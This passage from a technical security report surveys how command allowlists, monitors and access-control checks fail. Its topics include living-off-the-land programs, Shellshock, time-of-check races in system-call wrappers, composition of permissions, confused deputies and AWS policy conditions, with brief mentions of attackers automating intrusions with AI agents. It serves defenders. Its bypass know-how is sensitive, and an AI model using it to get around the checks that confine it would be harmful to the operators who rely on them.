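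App Control still has to let Windows itself run. According to *Signed, Trusted, Abused*, an article from a company that sells application-control software, the usual starting policies do this by trusting the programs that come with Windows, or everything Microsoft has signed. But Windows includes hundreds of signed programs for administration and development, and some of them will run any code they are given.

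### A block list of trusted programs

Microsoft responded by publishing a list of its own signed programs that can defeat an allowlist, with rules for blocking them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) encouraged administrators to test the rules and then apply them to programs they did not use. *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* (2025), by a Microsoft employee writing as paulberg, similarly advises blocking these programs unless the business absolutely needs them. Updating is enough for some programs, because only the older versions are dangerous.

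Australia's official security requirements include the list. According to Microsoft's guide to the requirements, organizations at the upper two of three maturity levels must apply it.

The block list is a denylist, and it depends on an allowlist also being in force. *Signed, Trusted, Abused* explains that the rules identify a program by a name stored inside the file, so renaming the file does not evade them. An attacker could alter the stored name, but that would invalidate the signature. Windows will refuse the altered copy if the policy allows only signed programs, but will run it if the organization uses the block list alone.

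Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) reported that many rules in the list were meant to cover every version of a program but had a mistyped upper limit for the version number. A copy altered to have a higher version number would not have matched the rule. The error probably came from Microsoft's documentation, which Microsoft corrected after the report. Varonis did not consider the error critical, because altering a program's version also breaks its signature.

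Blocking these programs can disrupt legitimate work, so even Microsoft makes exceptions. Smart App Control, a related Windows feature, enforces the same list "with a few exceptions for compatibility considerations", according to Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows*. The excepted programs remain available even though they are known to be dangerous.

### Living-off-the-land programs in Windows malware

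Two public catalogues, LOLBAS for Windows and GTFOBins for Linux, document living-off-the-land programs. They show that misuse is possible but not how often it happens. *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero et al., 2021) measured how often Windows malware misuses such programs.

Barr-Smith and colleagues collected 31,805,549 samples in nine datasets and, for about 16 million of them, obtained behaviour reports from VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files in a sandbox and records what they do. They searched the reports for commands and processes that used a program listed in LOLBAS, stored in the main Windows system directory or included in a set of well-known administration tools. A sample counted if it used at least one such program. The researchers checked some of the matches by hand and removed those that came from the sandbox itself.

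| Samples | Share that used a living-off-the-land program |
|---|---|
| Ordinary malware, average across datasets | 9.41% |
| Ordinary malware, range across datasets | 5.42% to 12.72% |
| Malware from advanced persistent threats | 26.26% |
| Legitimate software | 2.05% |

Advanced persistent threats are skilled, patient attackers, often working for a state. Their higher figure fits the idea that attackers who most need to stay hidden prefer trusted programs, but it comes from a much smaller set of samples, which Barr-Smith and colleagues gathered from published reports on such groups. Among ordinary malware, a minority of families accounted for much of the use of trusted programs.

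The figures probably understate the problem. Some malware does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox, and the study does not cover human attackers who type commands into a system they have already broken into. The study is also several years old and does not cover Linux.

Less than 2% of the recorded uses relied on a side effect that the program's designers had not intended. In the rest, the malware used programs for their normal purposes, such as changing settings, stopping other processes or scheduling jobs. Fixing the unintended side effects would have prevented very little of this. Blocking programs from starting other programs would also miss much of it, since a program can change a setting without starting another.

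Barr-Smith and colleagues also tested ten popular antivirus products by using six Windows programs to run code that gave a remote user control of the machine. The products detected four of the 60 combinations. Nine months after the researchers reported the results to the vendors, the products detected 25. In 19 of those 25 cases, the attack worked again after the researchers changed the delivered code but not the command that delivered it, which showed that the products were mostly detecting particular code rather than the misuse of the trusted program. Some vendors said broader rules would cause too many false alarms.

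### Removing programs that nobody needs

In February 2024, CISA and partner agencies from the United States and four other countries published guidance on living-off-the-land attacks (CISA, 2024). They had seen state-sponsored attackers from China and Russia use these methods to stay inside critical infrastructure. The guidance draws on investigations of real intrusions and on exercises in which CISA staff attacked government networks. It gives no figures for how well its recommendations work and warns that no solution is foolproof.

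One recommendation is to list the software on each machine and uninstall whatever it doesn't need. Another is to choose a small set of administrative tools for the whole network, and block or raise an alert on all others. According to CISA, people commonly and wrongly assume that a legitimate administrative tool is safe to allow everywhere. Its testers often found such tools available to ordinary users. They also found that one remote-administration tool had overly broad exceptions because administrators used it regularly.

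Removal is the most dependable of these measures, because an attacker cannot misuse a program that isn't there, and nobody has to interpret an alarm. It causes problems for people who need the program occasionally, perhaps during an emergency when there is little time to reinstall it. A server with one fixed job can do without most tools, but developers need interpreters and build tools for their work. Attackers can also bring their own programs, so removal works best alongside an allowlist that blocks them.

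### Limiting child processes

Where an organization has to keep a program, it can limit the program's ability to start other processes, known as *child processes*, as sudo's noexec does. Microsoft offers similar controls for Windows, called attack surface reduction rules. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* lists rules that stop a widely used PDF reader and Office's communication application from creating child processes. Another rule blocks processes that two remote-administration tools try to start. CISA (2025) recommends these rules to restrict attackers' use of malicious files and scripts to spread and stay on a network.

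These rules don't require judging whether a particular child process is harmful. The rule for PDF readers disrupts little work, because people rarely need a PDF reader to start other programs. The rule for remote administration tools is likely to be more disruptive, because administrators use them to start processes on other machines. Microsoft lets organizations exclude particular files or folders from a rule, which restores the blocked work but also lets an attacker who can use the excluded program get around the rule.

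Banning all child processes is impractical for a shell or build tool. The alternative is to check each child against an allowlist, as sudo's intercept mode does. The administrator must then list every helper the program legitimately starts, and a software update can change which helpers it needs. If the list includes another interpreter, the same problem arises with that interpreter.

### Watching for unusual behaviour

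When people need a program's ability to start other programs, the remaining defense is to monitor how they use it. CISA recommends recording detailed logs, establishing a baseline of normal activity and investigating departures from it. For example, if only one account ever runs a certain tool, and always with the same arguments, any other use can raise an alert. Monitoring doesn't block legitimate work, but it usually detects an attack only after the program has started.

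False alarms are the main cost. The figures from Barr-Smith and colleagues give a rough idea of the number. Suppose that one in every thousand programs on a network is malicious, and that an alarm sounds whenever a program uses a living-off-the-land program. Among a million programs:

- 1,000 are malicious, and 9.41% of them, or about 94, set off the alarm.
- 999,000 are legitimate, and 2.05% of them, or about 20,500, set off the alarm.

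That is about 218 false alarms for each real one, and the alarm misses more than 90% of the malware. The proportion of malicious programs is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out administrators who use these tools by hand, whose activity would add false alarms.

A narrower rule that targets particular uses of these programs can do better. Barr-Smith and colleagues found that malware used them more often than legitimate software did to gather information about a system, change its settings registry or arrange to run again later. But the most common purpose in both groups was to run other code through the trusted program, so an alarm for that purpose would have particular trouble telling malware from legitimate software.

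CISA describes the same difficulty from experience. Administrators use these tools every day, and automated systems such as vulnerability scanners regularly do things that look suspicious. In CISA's exercises, some organizations had more alerts than their staff could handle, and others had no baseline, so analysts could not tell what was unusual. Defenders rarely noticed when CISA's testers used publicly known methods of this kind. Like allowlists, baselines should be most useful on machines that run the same few jobs.

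CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA found that these agents increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the techniques. The same baselines should therefore still apply, but defenders have less time to act on an alert. According to the 2024 joint guidance, investigations in large organizations can take several months, while the attackers continue to expand their access.

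## Names, environment and timing: what an approved command refers to

A shell escape changes what a program does after it starts, but the meaning of an approved command can also change before then. Most of the words in a command are names, and what they refer to depends on things outside the text. In `wc -l notes/april.txt`, `wc` refers to whichever program the shell finds under that name, and `notes/april.txt` refers to whichever file the kernel finds at that path, starting from the current directory.

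### Where names get their meaning

| Outside the text | What it is | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | A named string that a process hands to the programs it starts | When a shell or program starts, or later when it reads the variable |
| Startup file | Commands that a shell runs before the ones it was given | When the shell starts |
| Alias | Replacement text for a word | While the shell splits the line into tokens |
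| Shell function | A group of commands stored under a name | At command lookup, before the search path |
| Search path | The list of directories in the PATH variable | At command lookup |
| Current directory | The starting point for names that do not begin with a slash | Whenever the kernel looks up such a name |
| Symbolic link | A file that points to another name | Whenever the kernel follows it |
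| Configuration file | Settings that a program reads for itself | After the program starts |

Under The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the shell replaces an alias while reading the line, so all later steps work on the replacement. Oregon State University's *Alias Substitution* warns that aliases can override any command and that quoting the command's name is the only reliable way to avoid them. Starting a new shell for each line discards aliases that earlier lines defined, but a startup file can define them again.

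According to GNU's *Command Search and Execution*, Bash looks up a name without a slash first among functions, then among built-in commands, then in the directories in PATH. The POSIX rules put a few special built-in commands ahead of functions, so a checker has to follow the order of the shell that will run the command. Bash also caches the location of a program it has found and skips the search next time. If someone later installs a program of the same name in an earlier PATH directory, a checker that searches afresh will find the new program while Bash runs the old one.

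Environment variables can also make a shell run code. According to DOKK's *bash*, when Bash starts in order to run a script, it first runs the commands in any file named by a certain variable. Approving the script therefore isn't enough if somebody else controls its environment. Configuration files can similarly change what a command does after it has been approved. A file in the user's home directory could redefine an rsync option that rssh had approved, and settings files in code repositories have caused comparable flaws in AI agents.

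### Shellshock

The startup variable is a documented feature, and programmers know not to let untrusted users set it. Shellshock (CVE-2014-6271) was more serious because it made almost any environment variable dangerous.

Bash can pass functions to other copies of Bash by storing their definitions in environment variables. At startup, each new copy used to parse every variable whose value began like a function definition. If commands followed the definition, Bash ran them before it processed the command it had been started to run.

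Text from strangers often ends up in environment variables. Web servers that use CGI, the convention behind phf, put parts of each visitor's request into them. Wheeler (2014) explains in *Shellshock* that a system was exploitable if an attacker could control the contents of one variable and get it to a vulnerable copy of Bash. Attackers soon used the flaw to build a network of hijacked machines.

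Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-6271* (2014) also lists the OpenSSH server's fixed commands as a way to exploit the Bash flaw. These are exact-match rules, and there was nothing wrong with the approved command. But the server stored the client's original request in an environment variable. If it then started the fixed command through Bash, Bash could run code from the request that the fixed command had replaced.

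Chet Ramey, Bash's lead developer, first repaired the flaw by making Bash stop at the end of the function definition. But Bash still parsed every variable that looked like a function, using a parser not designed to withstand hostile input. Within hours of the public announcement on 24 September, Tavis Ormandy reported an error in that parser. Red Hat's *CVE-2014-7169 bash* (2014) recorded early the next morning that the fix was incomplete. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2014-7169*, malformed function definitions could still let a remote attacker write to files. Researchers soon found four more parser errors.

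Florian Weimer at Red Hat devised the lasting fix, which makes Bash look for functions only in variables whose names have a special prefix and suffix. Ramey adopted a slightly altered version on 27 September. The fix works because an attacker can often choose a variable's value but rarely its name. Weimer (2014), in *CVE-2014-6271*, had already pointed out that a patched Bash would still import functions that override commands. He did not consider this an immediate vulnerability, since anyone who can set variables with specific names already has other ways to influence a script.

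NetBSD and FreeBSD disabled automatic import altogether, so scripts that rely on it must enable it explicitly. Either repair protects Bash even if its parser contains undiscovered errors, whereas the first fix depended on the parser being correct.

### How sudo fixes the surroundings of a command

sudo's default of giving each command a minimal new environment offers some protection against flaws like this. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, sudo also removes any variable whose value looks like an exported Bash function, unless the rules match both its name and its value. It sets HOME, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, to that of the account the command will run under. The manual strongly discourages keeping the user's own value. Many programs look for configuration files in the home directory, so a user who controls that directory may be able to run commands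 without restriction.

Administrators could easily miss that a rule allowing ALL commands also lets the user turn off the environment reset, unless they separately forbid it.

An administrator can also replace the user's search path with a fixed one, though the manual lists this setting as off by default. It matters most for approved scripts that start other programs by their bare names, because the sudo rule covers only the script. sudo ignores the current directory when it appears in PATH, but it still runs the command from the user's current directory unless the administrator specifies another. A relative file name in an approved script can therefore refer to different files depending on where the user runs it.

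sudo's hash check has to deal with timing as well. Suppose sudo computed a script's hash, found that it matched, and then started the script by name. Anyone who could write to the directory could put a different file under that name in between. When a rule includes a hash, sudo therefore keeps the file open after checking it and asks the kernel to run the open file. Changing what the name refers to no longer has any effect.

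This does not help if the user can write to the file, because they can change its contents after the check without replacing it. It also requires operating system support. A script started this way receives a reference to the open file instead of its own path, so scripts that use their path may not work correctly.

### A timeline of the gap

The hash check is one case of the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Nobody has to be hostile for the gap to cause harm. Suppose the policy permits reading files in notes but not in the archive:

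| Step | Checker and executor | Another process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checker looks up `notes/april.txt`, finds an ordinary file and approves the command | |
| 2 | | A clean-up job moves the file to the archive and leaves a link in its place |
| 3 | The executor starts `wc` with the approved arguments | |
| 4 | `wc` opens `notes/april.txt`, and the kernel follows the link into the archive | |

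The gap runs from step 1 to step 4. Let m₁ be the state of the machine at the check and m₂ its state at the use. The checker has judged E(s, m₁), but the effect is E(s, m₂). The command's text doesn't change, so comparing it again just before step 3 would not detect a change in the machine's state.

### Garfinkel's experience with Janus

Some tools check a program's requests to the kernel, called *system calls*, instead of its command line. This approach, *system call interposition*, avoids having to parse shell text and lets the tool inspect each file name as the program tries to open it. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several versions of one such tool, Janus. When a program made a sensitive call, a small kernel module paused it and passed the details to an ordinary process, which applied the policy and returned a decision.

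Garfinkel sorted the problems into five groups:

- copying the kernel's state or rules incorrectly
- overlooking indirect routes to a resource
- races between the check and the use
- restricting a complex interface incompletely
- harm caused by refusing a call

In the first group, for example, Janus kept its own record of the types of a program's network connections. The record could become wrong because Janus did not account for every call that affected it. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had read it, yet the mistake remained for years until a rewrite. Querying the kernel directly fixed it.

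The races involved links, the current directory and arguments in memory that several processes could change. A common remedy is to resolve a file name to its canonical form, with all links followed, and check that. Garfinkel explained that this fails because another process can change what the canonical name refers to before the kernel uses it. He also considered several rules restricting links, but one overlooked existing links, another overlooked renamed directories, and a third overlooked links in the earlier parts of a path. He doubted that restricting calls alone could solve the problem without making the tool fragile.

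In the fifth group, refusing a system call can make a program less safe. Some programs start with root's privileges and then make a system call to give them up. If a tool refuses that call and the program ignores the error, the program keeps running with root's privileges. Garfinkel found this weakness in several common FreeBSD services. A filter that refuses a command before it starts avoids this problem, because the program never runs.

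He mainly recommended relying on the kernel. Janus's module came to use the kernel's own code to resolve file names in the monitored program's context. It also copied arguments into kernel memory before checking them, so that other processes could no longer alter them. For files, he proposed making programs follow a safe sequence of calls or having a trusted process open files for them. Janus still did not support programs with several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory.

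This is one developer's account of one tool, and it doesn't measure how common each problem was. The paper is still relevant, though. MIT's operating systems course notes, *System call interposition* (2025), cover it, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) proposes solutions to the pitfalls of interposition.

### Watson's tests of system-call wrappers

Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) examined GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, three systems whose *wrappers* ran checks around each system call. The wrapper and the kernel each copied arguments such as file names from the program's memory, at slightly different times, so another thread or process sharing that memory could change an argument between the two copies. The wrappers therefore did not guarantee complete mediation, even though every call passed through them and the program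 could not tamper with their code.

Of the 23 GSWTK wrappers Watson considered, 16 had at least one vulnerability. He confirmed the attack by experiment on some of them and inspected the rest. The wrappers that resisted attack relied on information the program could not change after making the call, such as the kernel's record of the program's privileges. Watson also broke protections in Systrace and CerbNG and showed that single-processor machines were vulnerable.

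The races affected logs as well as permissions. A prerelease version of sudo used Systrace to record the commands users ran. Watson made it record the wrong ones, so reviewing the log would not have revealed what had happened.

Shortening the gap did not help much. In GSWTK it often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's machine. In sudo's monitoring it lasted more than 430,000 cycles, or about 134 microseconds. Watson succeeded every time, with no measurable difference in effort. When a filter asks a person for approval, the gap lasts as long as the person takes to answer. A five-second answer makes the gap more than 30,000 times as long as the one in sudo's monitoring.

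Watson found the existing defences inadequate. CerbNG made the relevant memory read-only during a call, but its implementation had flaws, and the method can disrupt legitimate programs whose threads share that memory. He recommended checking inside the kernel, at the point where the kernel uses the object, and locking the object so that nothing can change it between the check and the use. His examples of systems that build checks into the kernel include Linux Security Modules and the TrustedBSD MAC Framework.

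Watson had helped design the TrustedBSD framework, so he was partly recommending his own work, but his experiments support the argument well. He also acknowledged that a framework cannot hold some of the locks while it waits for an ordinary process to make the decision, and that concurrency bugs remain possible inside the kernel.

### Absolute paths and a clean environment

The cheapest repairs remove names that the caller can redefine. In Python, a program can fix most of the surroundings in one call:

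```
subprocess.run(
    ["/usr/bin/wc", "-l", "april.txt"],
    cwd="/srv/notes",
    env={"PATH": "/usr/bin"},
)
```

No shell is involved, so aliases and shell functions have no effect. The absolute path avoids the search for `wc`, `cwd` sets the current directory, and `env` replaces the inherited environment. These measures are easy to apply to a fixed task but more awkward for developers' tools, which often need variables that describe the project or the user's settings. Every variable a developer restores needs the same scrutiny as an allowlist entry.

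Because an absolute path is still a name, it is dependable only if untrusted users cannot change the file or any directory leading to it. A file argument such as `april.txt` could also be a link, which `wc` would follow. Clearing environment variables leaves configuration files in place, including any that a program looks for in its current directory.

### Binding approval to the object

A stronger repair is to open the file first, check the open file, and pass that to the program:

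```
with open("/srv/notes/april.txt", "rb") as f:
    if allowed(f):
        subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/wc", "-l"], stdin=f)
```

`wc` reads the file from its standard input and never looks up the name, so replacing `april.txt` after the check has no effect. The function `allowed` has to examine the open file, for example by comparing its identity with a list. If it looked up the path again, it might check a different file from the one `wc` reads. Sudo uses the same idea when it runs a program it has already opened, and both methods are vulnerable if someone can still change the file's contents. A private copy solves that problem, but making it takes time and space.

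Many programs accept only file names, or open further files that the caller cannot predict. A checker can sometimes handle these programs by inspecting what the kernel has already loaded. In the tracing version of its intercept mode, sudo now pauses each new program after execve has finished but before the program runs. It compares the path, arguments and environment with those it approved, and kills the program if they differ. This comparison narrows the gap the manual describes in intercept mode, but does not cover files the program opens later. It also prevents programs that change their root directory from starting others, because the paths no longer match.

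Even a careful check of this kind is easy to get wrong. The editing command in sudo now refuses to edit files in directories the user can write to, but the first version of that protection had its own race condition.

### Enforcement at the point of use

A check in the kernel applies to the file the program is opening, whichever alias, link or directory led to it. It also covers files the program selects while running, which no inspection of the command could list in advance. This makes it the best of these repairs against a hostile user, provided the rules are in force before the program starts and the program cannot loosen them.

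A drawback of enforcing the policy in the kernel is that somebody has to express it in terms of files, processes and network connections. This is easy for a rule like "`wc` may read files in notes" but hard for "the user may count the lines in the file they were shown". If the policy permits every file in notes, the kernel will let `wc` read may.txt even though the user approved only april.txt.

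## Harmless steps that do harm in sequence

A kernel that checks each file as a program opens it still checks only one access at a time, and some harm comes only from a combination of actions. Suppose a program that answers customers' questions may read a file containing a database password, because it has to log in to the database, and may send messages, because it has to reply to customers. If the program reads the password and then puts it in a message, the password leaves the organization, which no rule was meant to permit.

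*Composition* is a failure in which each call satisfies the rule that applies to it, but the calls together produce an effect that no rule would permit. For a sequence of calls s₁ to sₙ, every E(sᵢ) is in P, but E(s₁ … sₙ) is not. This can happen even when the checker and executor agree on every call and every name refers to the right object. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) describes the same problem for changes to access rights, which "may appear innocent enough in isolation" but have an undesirable cumulative effect.

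### Checkers with and without a memory

Take the policy "send nothing after reading the secret". A checker that keeps no history has to give the same answer to a send whatever came before it, so it has only a few options:

| Calls, in order | Policy | Checker that allows both | Checker that refuses reads | Checker that refuses sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | Permitted | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
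| send | Permitted | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| send, read | Permitted | Allows | Refuses the read | Refuses the send |
| read, send | Forbidden | Allows | Refuses the read | Refuses the send |

None of these checkers enforces the policy exactly. Allowing both calls lets violations through, and refusing either one blocks legitimate work. Searching each message for the password fails if the program encodes the password first.

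One remembered fact is enough to fix this:

```
secret_read = False

def check(call):
    global secret_read
    if call == "send" and secret_read:
        stop_program()
    if call == "read secret":
        secret_read = True
```

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) used almost the same example to introduce *security automata*. A security automaton has states and a rule for moving between them as the program takes each step. If the rule provides no move for the next step, the monitor stops the program. The automaton for this example has two states, "not read" and "read". A checker without history is an automaton with only one state, so it can enforce only policies that can be checked one call at a time.

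### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Operating-system kernels and firewalls mostly work this way. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with different input. An enforceable policy must therefore meet three conditions:

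1. It judges each run of the program on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
2. If a partial run violates the policy, no later step can put that right. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a repair.
3. Every violation happens after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that no monitor of this type can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property. For example, after a customer pays, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

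The theorem doesn't imply that a monitor can enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. A monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is set in execution steps instead of seconds.

According to Schneider, returning an error instead of stopping the program does not let a monitor enforce any more policies. Other researchers have since proved that monitors that can insert their own actions or suppress a program's actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

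Basin (2012) notes that history-based access control, where a decision depends on earlier calls, falls within Schneider's class. An organization can keep its rules for individual calls and add a rule about sequences, because monitors running together enforce all of their policies.

The steps are hard to define. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. Denylists have the same problem. The monitor also needs a history that covers every program involved and that none of them can alter. If it keeps a separate history for each process, one process can read the password and pass it to another, which can send it because its own history shows no read.

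Even if this rule worked perfectly, it would be useless for the customer-service program, because the program reads its password when it starts and the rule would then block every reply.

### Information flow

What the organization cares about is whether a message depends on the password, not whether it came after the password. A policy about such dependence is an *information-flow* policy, and it fails Schneider's first condition. Compare two programs:

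- Program A reads the password and always sends "done".
- Program B reads the password, then sends "done" if it begins with a letter and "ready" if it doesn't.

If the password begins with a letter, programs A and B both read it and send "done". A monitor observes identical runs, but only B has revealed something about the password, because B would have sent something else if the password had not begun with a letter. The monitor can't observe this difference because that run never took place. B could reveal the whole password by answering enough questions of this type.

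A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading. Schneider notes that all monitors meant to prevent information flow work this way. However, they also stop harmless programs such as A.

An *information-flow check* is meant to reduce that problem by labelling data. It marks the password and everything computed from it, and blocks marked data from being sent. Rajani, Garg and Rezk compare two versions of this technique in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They apply it in the opposite direction, to stop untrusted data from influencing protected data, but the distinction is the same. Explicit tracking follows data only as the program copies it, so it would catch a message containing the password but miss B, whose messages come from its own text. Full tracking also marks whatever the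 program does as a result of testing marked data, so it would catch B, but it takes much more computation than explicit tracking.

Both versions require tracking data inside the program, which a filter that inspects only command lines cannot do. Such a filter could mark the whole process once it has read the secret, but that is the same as the earlier ban on sending.

### Rights that change

The permissions in these examples stay fixed, but most systems allow some actions that change permissions, such as sharing a file you own. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether an algorithm can determine in advance if someone could ever gain a right they should not have.

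Their model is a table called an *access matrix*, with a row for each subject (a user or process), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Sharing a file looks like this:

```
share(owner, friend, file):
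    if "own" is in cell (owner, file)
    then enter "read" into cell (friend, file)
```

A right can *leak* if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that leakage is undecidable for arbitrary lists of commands and starting tables.

The proof builds a list of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and the rights it holds over itself record the cell's symbol. Another right marks the machine's position and state. Each command carries out one step of the machine, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine this for every Turing machine.

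Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and corrected them, but the undecidability theorem stands. As with the results on comparing parsers, it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular system is safe. Restricting the model can also make the question decidable:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? | What the restriction costs |
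|---|---|---|
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but no fast method is known that covers all such systems | No command can create a file and record its owner |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but probably only in exponential time | No new users or files |
| Commands never delete anything, and each tests at most one right | Yes | Many useful policies have to test two or more rights |
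| Every object has a fixed type, and the types do not create each other in a circle (Schematic Protection Model) | Yes | Little, according to its designer |
| Only the rules of the take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system | Other rules for sharing |
| Only the rules of the Graham-Denning model | Yes, in time proportional to the cube of the input's size | Other rules for ownership |

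Harrison and colleagues proved the first two results and called the single-change systems "not terribly realistic". The next two come from a survey of the field by Sandhu, who designed the Schematic Protection Model. The question becomes undecidable again if commands without deletion can test two rights.

In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara supplied the algorithm for the Graham-Denning model, an early scheme in which owners decide who may use their objects. They call it a myth that leakage is undecidable whenever owners control access, and suspect that people confused such systems with the much more general 1976 model.

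### Routine permissions that add up

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) studies how rights spread in a model designed in response to the 1976 result. A subject with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds. A "grant" right lets a subject pass on its own rights. If ana can take from a backup job that can read the payroll files, ana can read them too. Snyder calls this theft when no original holder of the right grants it. Chains of such steps can be long, but testing whether a right can be shared at all takes only linear time.

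Cloud permissions can combine in a similar way. Suppose ana is allowed to start jobs in her company's cloud account and choose which existing service account each job runs under. Developers commonly need both permissions. If one of those service accounts can read the payroll files, ana can write a job that reads them, even though her own account cannot. The permission to choose a service account works much like a take right. A reviewer who examines ana's permissions one at a time may see nothing unusual.

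To find such combinations, a reviewer can treat every permission of a service account that ana can assign as ana's own, then do the same for any accounts that service account can assign. The fix is to let ana assign only accounts with no permissions beyond hers. This probably means creating and maintaining more accounts, each with a narrower purpose.

Reviewers who leave trusted programs out of such an analysis may miss leaks. Harrison and colleagues proposed deleting reliable subjects from the matrix before testing for leaks, but Li and Tripunitara object that a trusted subject that never starts anything harmful can still serve as an intermediary for someone who does.

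### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy, such as the web program that could read the payroll files for a visitor, is an intermediary of this kind. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics on how people used it, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, which destroyed the billing information.

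Hardy considered several checks the compiler might have made. It couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reason to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write to its own directory either, since some users might have legitimate access to files there. A list of sensitive files would have needed an update whenever somebody added one.

The underlying problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and others needed to choose between permissions that had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

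### Capabilities and their limits

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would never look up a file by a user-supplied name.

UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to get this effect on Unix. A launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the user names the billing file, the launcher cannot open it, and the compiler never receives it. Passing `wc` an open file, which protects against a change of name, therefore also makes access depend on the permissions of the program that opened the file.

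Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities do not stop every confused-deputy attack. They define a program as free of such attacks if, for every protected object, either the attacker cannot influence what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities protect the compiler because the attacker would have to supply a reference to the billing file and doesn't have one. They don't help when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences only the value, as when a web server writes visitors' input to its own database.

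Capabilities prevent all such attacks in programs that meet certain restrictions, but Rajani and colleagues say those restrictions rule out almost everything useful. Fully tracking where data came from works without the restrictions but adds more runtime overhead. It must still allow legitimate influence. A user's source code should affect the size of the bill, so the programmer has to correctly exempt that part of the compiler from the check.

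Hardy also warned that adding capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes gave a system the disadvantages of both. Hardy wanted operating systems to be built on capabilities, and reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones. This is an insider's account, since Hardy worked for the company behind one of these systems. It offers little to an organization that cannot replace its operating system.

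Capabilities don't prevent composition either. A program that holds one capability for reading the password file and another for sending messages can still send the file's contents in a message. But capabilities do make it easier to give a program only one of the two.

### Deputies in the cloud

Cloud services often act for many customers at once, which puts them in the compiler's position. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* distinguishes cases where the deputy is an outside company with access to a customer's account from cases where it is one of Amazon's own services.

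NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) explains how to keep an outside company from using one customer's permissions on behalf of another. Suppose Bob and Carol are both customers of a company that works on their cloud accounts. Bob has created a role, a set of permissions that the company's service can take on. If Carol tells the company that Bob's role is hers, the service might use it on her behalf. To prevent this, Bob adds a condition to the role that requires each request to include an identifier the company associates with him. When the company acts for Carol, it sends her identifier, so AWS refuses the request.

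AWS recommends similar conditions for calls between its own services. These can restrict a permission to calls made for a particular resource. Like Tymshare's extra system call, they let the deputy indicate whose authority it is using. They are easier to adopt than capabilities because they fit into existing permission rules, but they work only where somebody has written them. If Bob leaves the condition out of his role, AWS doesn't check the identifier, even if the company sends the right one with every request.

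## Policy engines for API calls

The condition on Bob's role works because an AWS policy engine evaluates it before the request goes ahead. The engine relies on other components to supply facts about each request and to enforce its decision.

### How a request gets a decision

NIST's *Glossary* divides the work among a *policy enforcement point*, which receives the request and enforces the decision; a *policy decision point*, which evaluates the rules; and a *policy information point*, which supplies the facts the rules need. The decision point is what this report has called the checker, and the enforcement point sits in front of the executor.

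Suppose a university keeps the files for a course in cloud storage, and a student asks to read the exam:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the request before the storage service acts on it.
2. It sends the decision point a description of the request: who is asking (a student), the action (read), the resource (`cs240/Exam.pdf`) and the context, such as the network the request came from.
3. The decision point looks up any other facts that the rules mention, evaluates the rules and returns "allow" or "deny".
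4. The enforcement point passes the request on or refuses it.

The policy might consist of two rules, simplified here from an example by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*:

```
allow   everyone   read   cs240/*
deny    students   read   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

In AWS's policy language, a request succeeds only if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference.

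| Request | Does the allow rule match? | Does the deny rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
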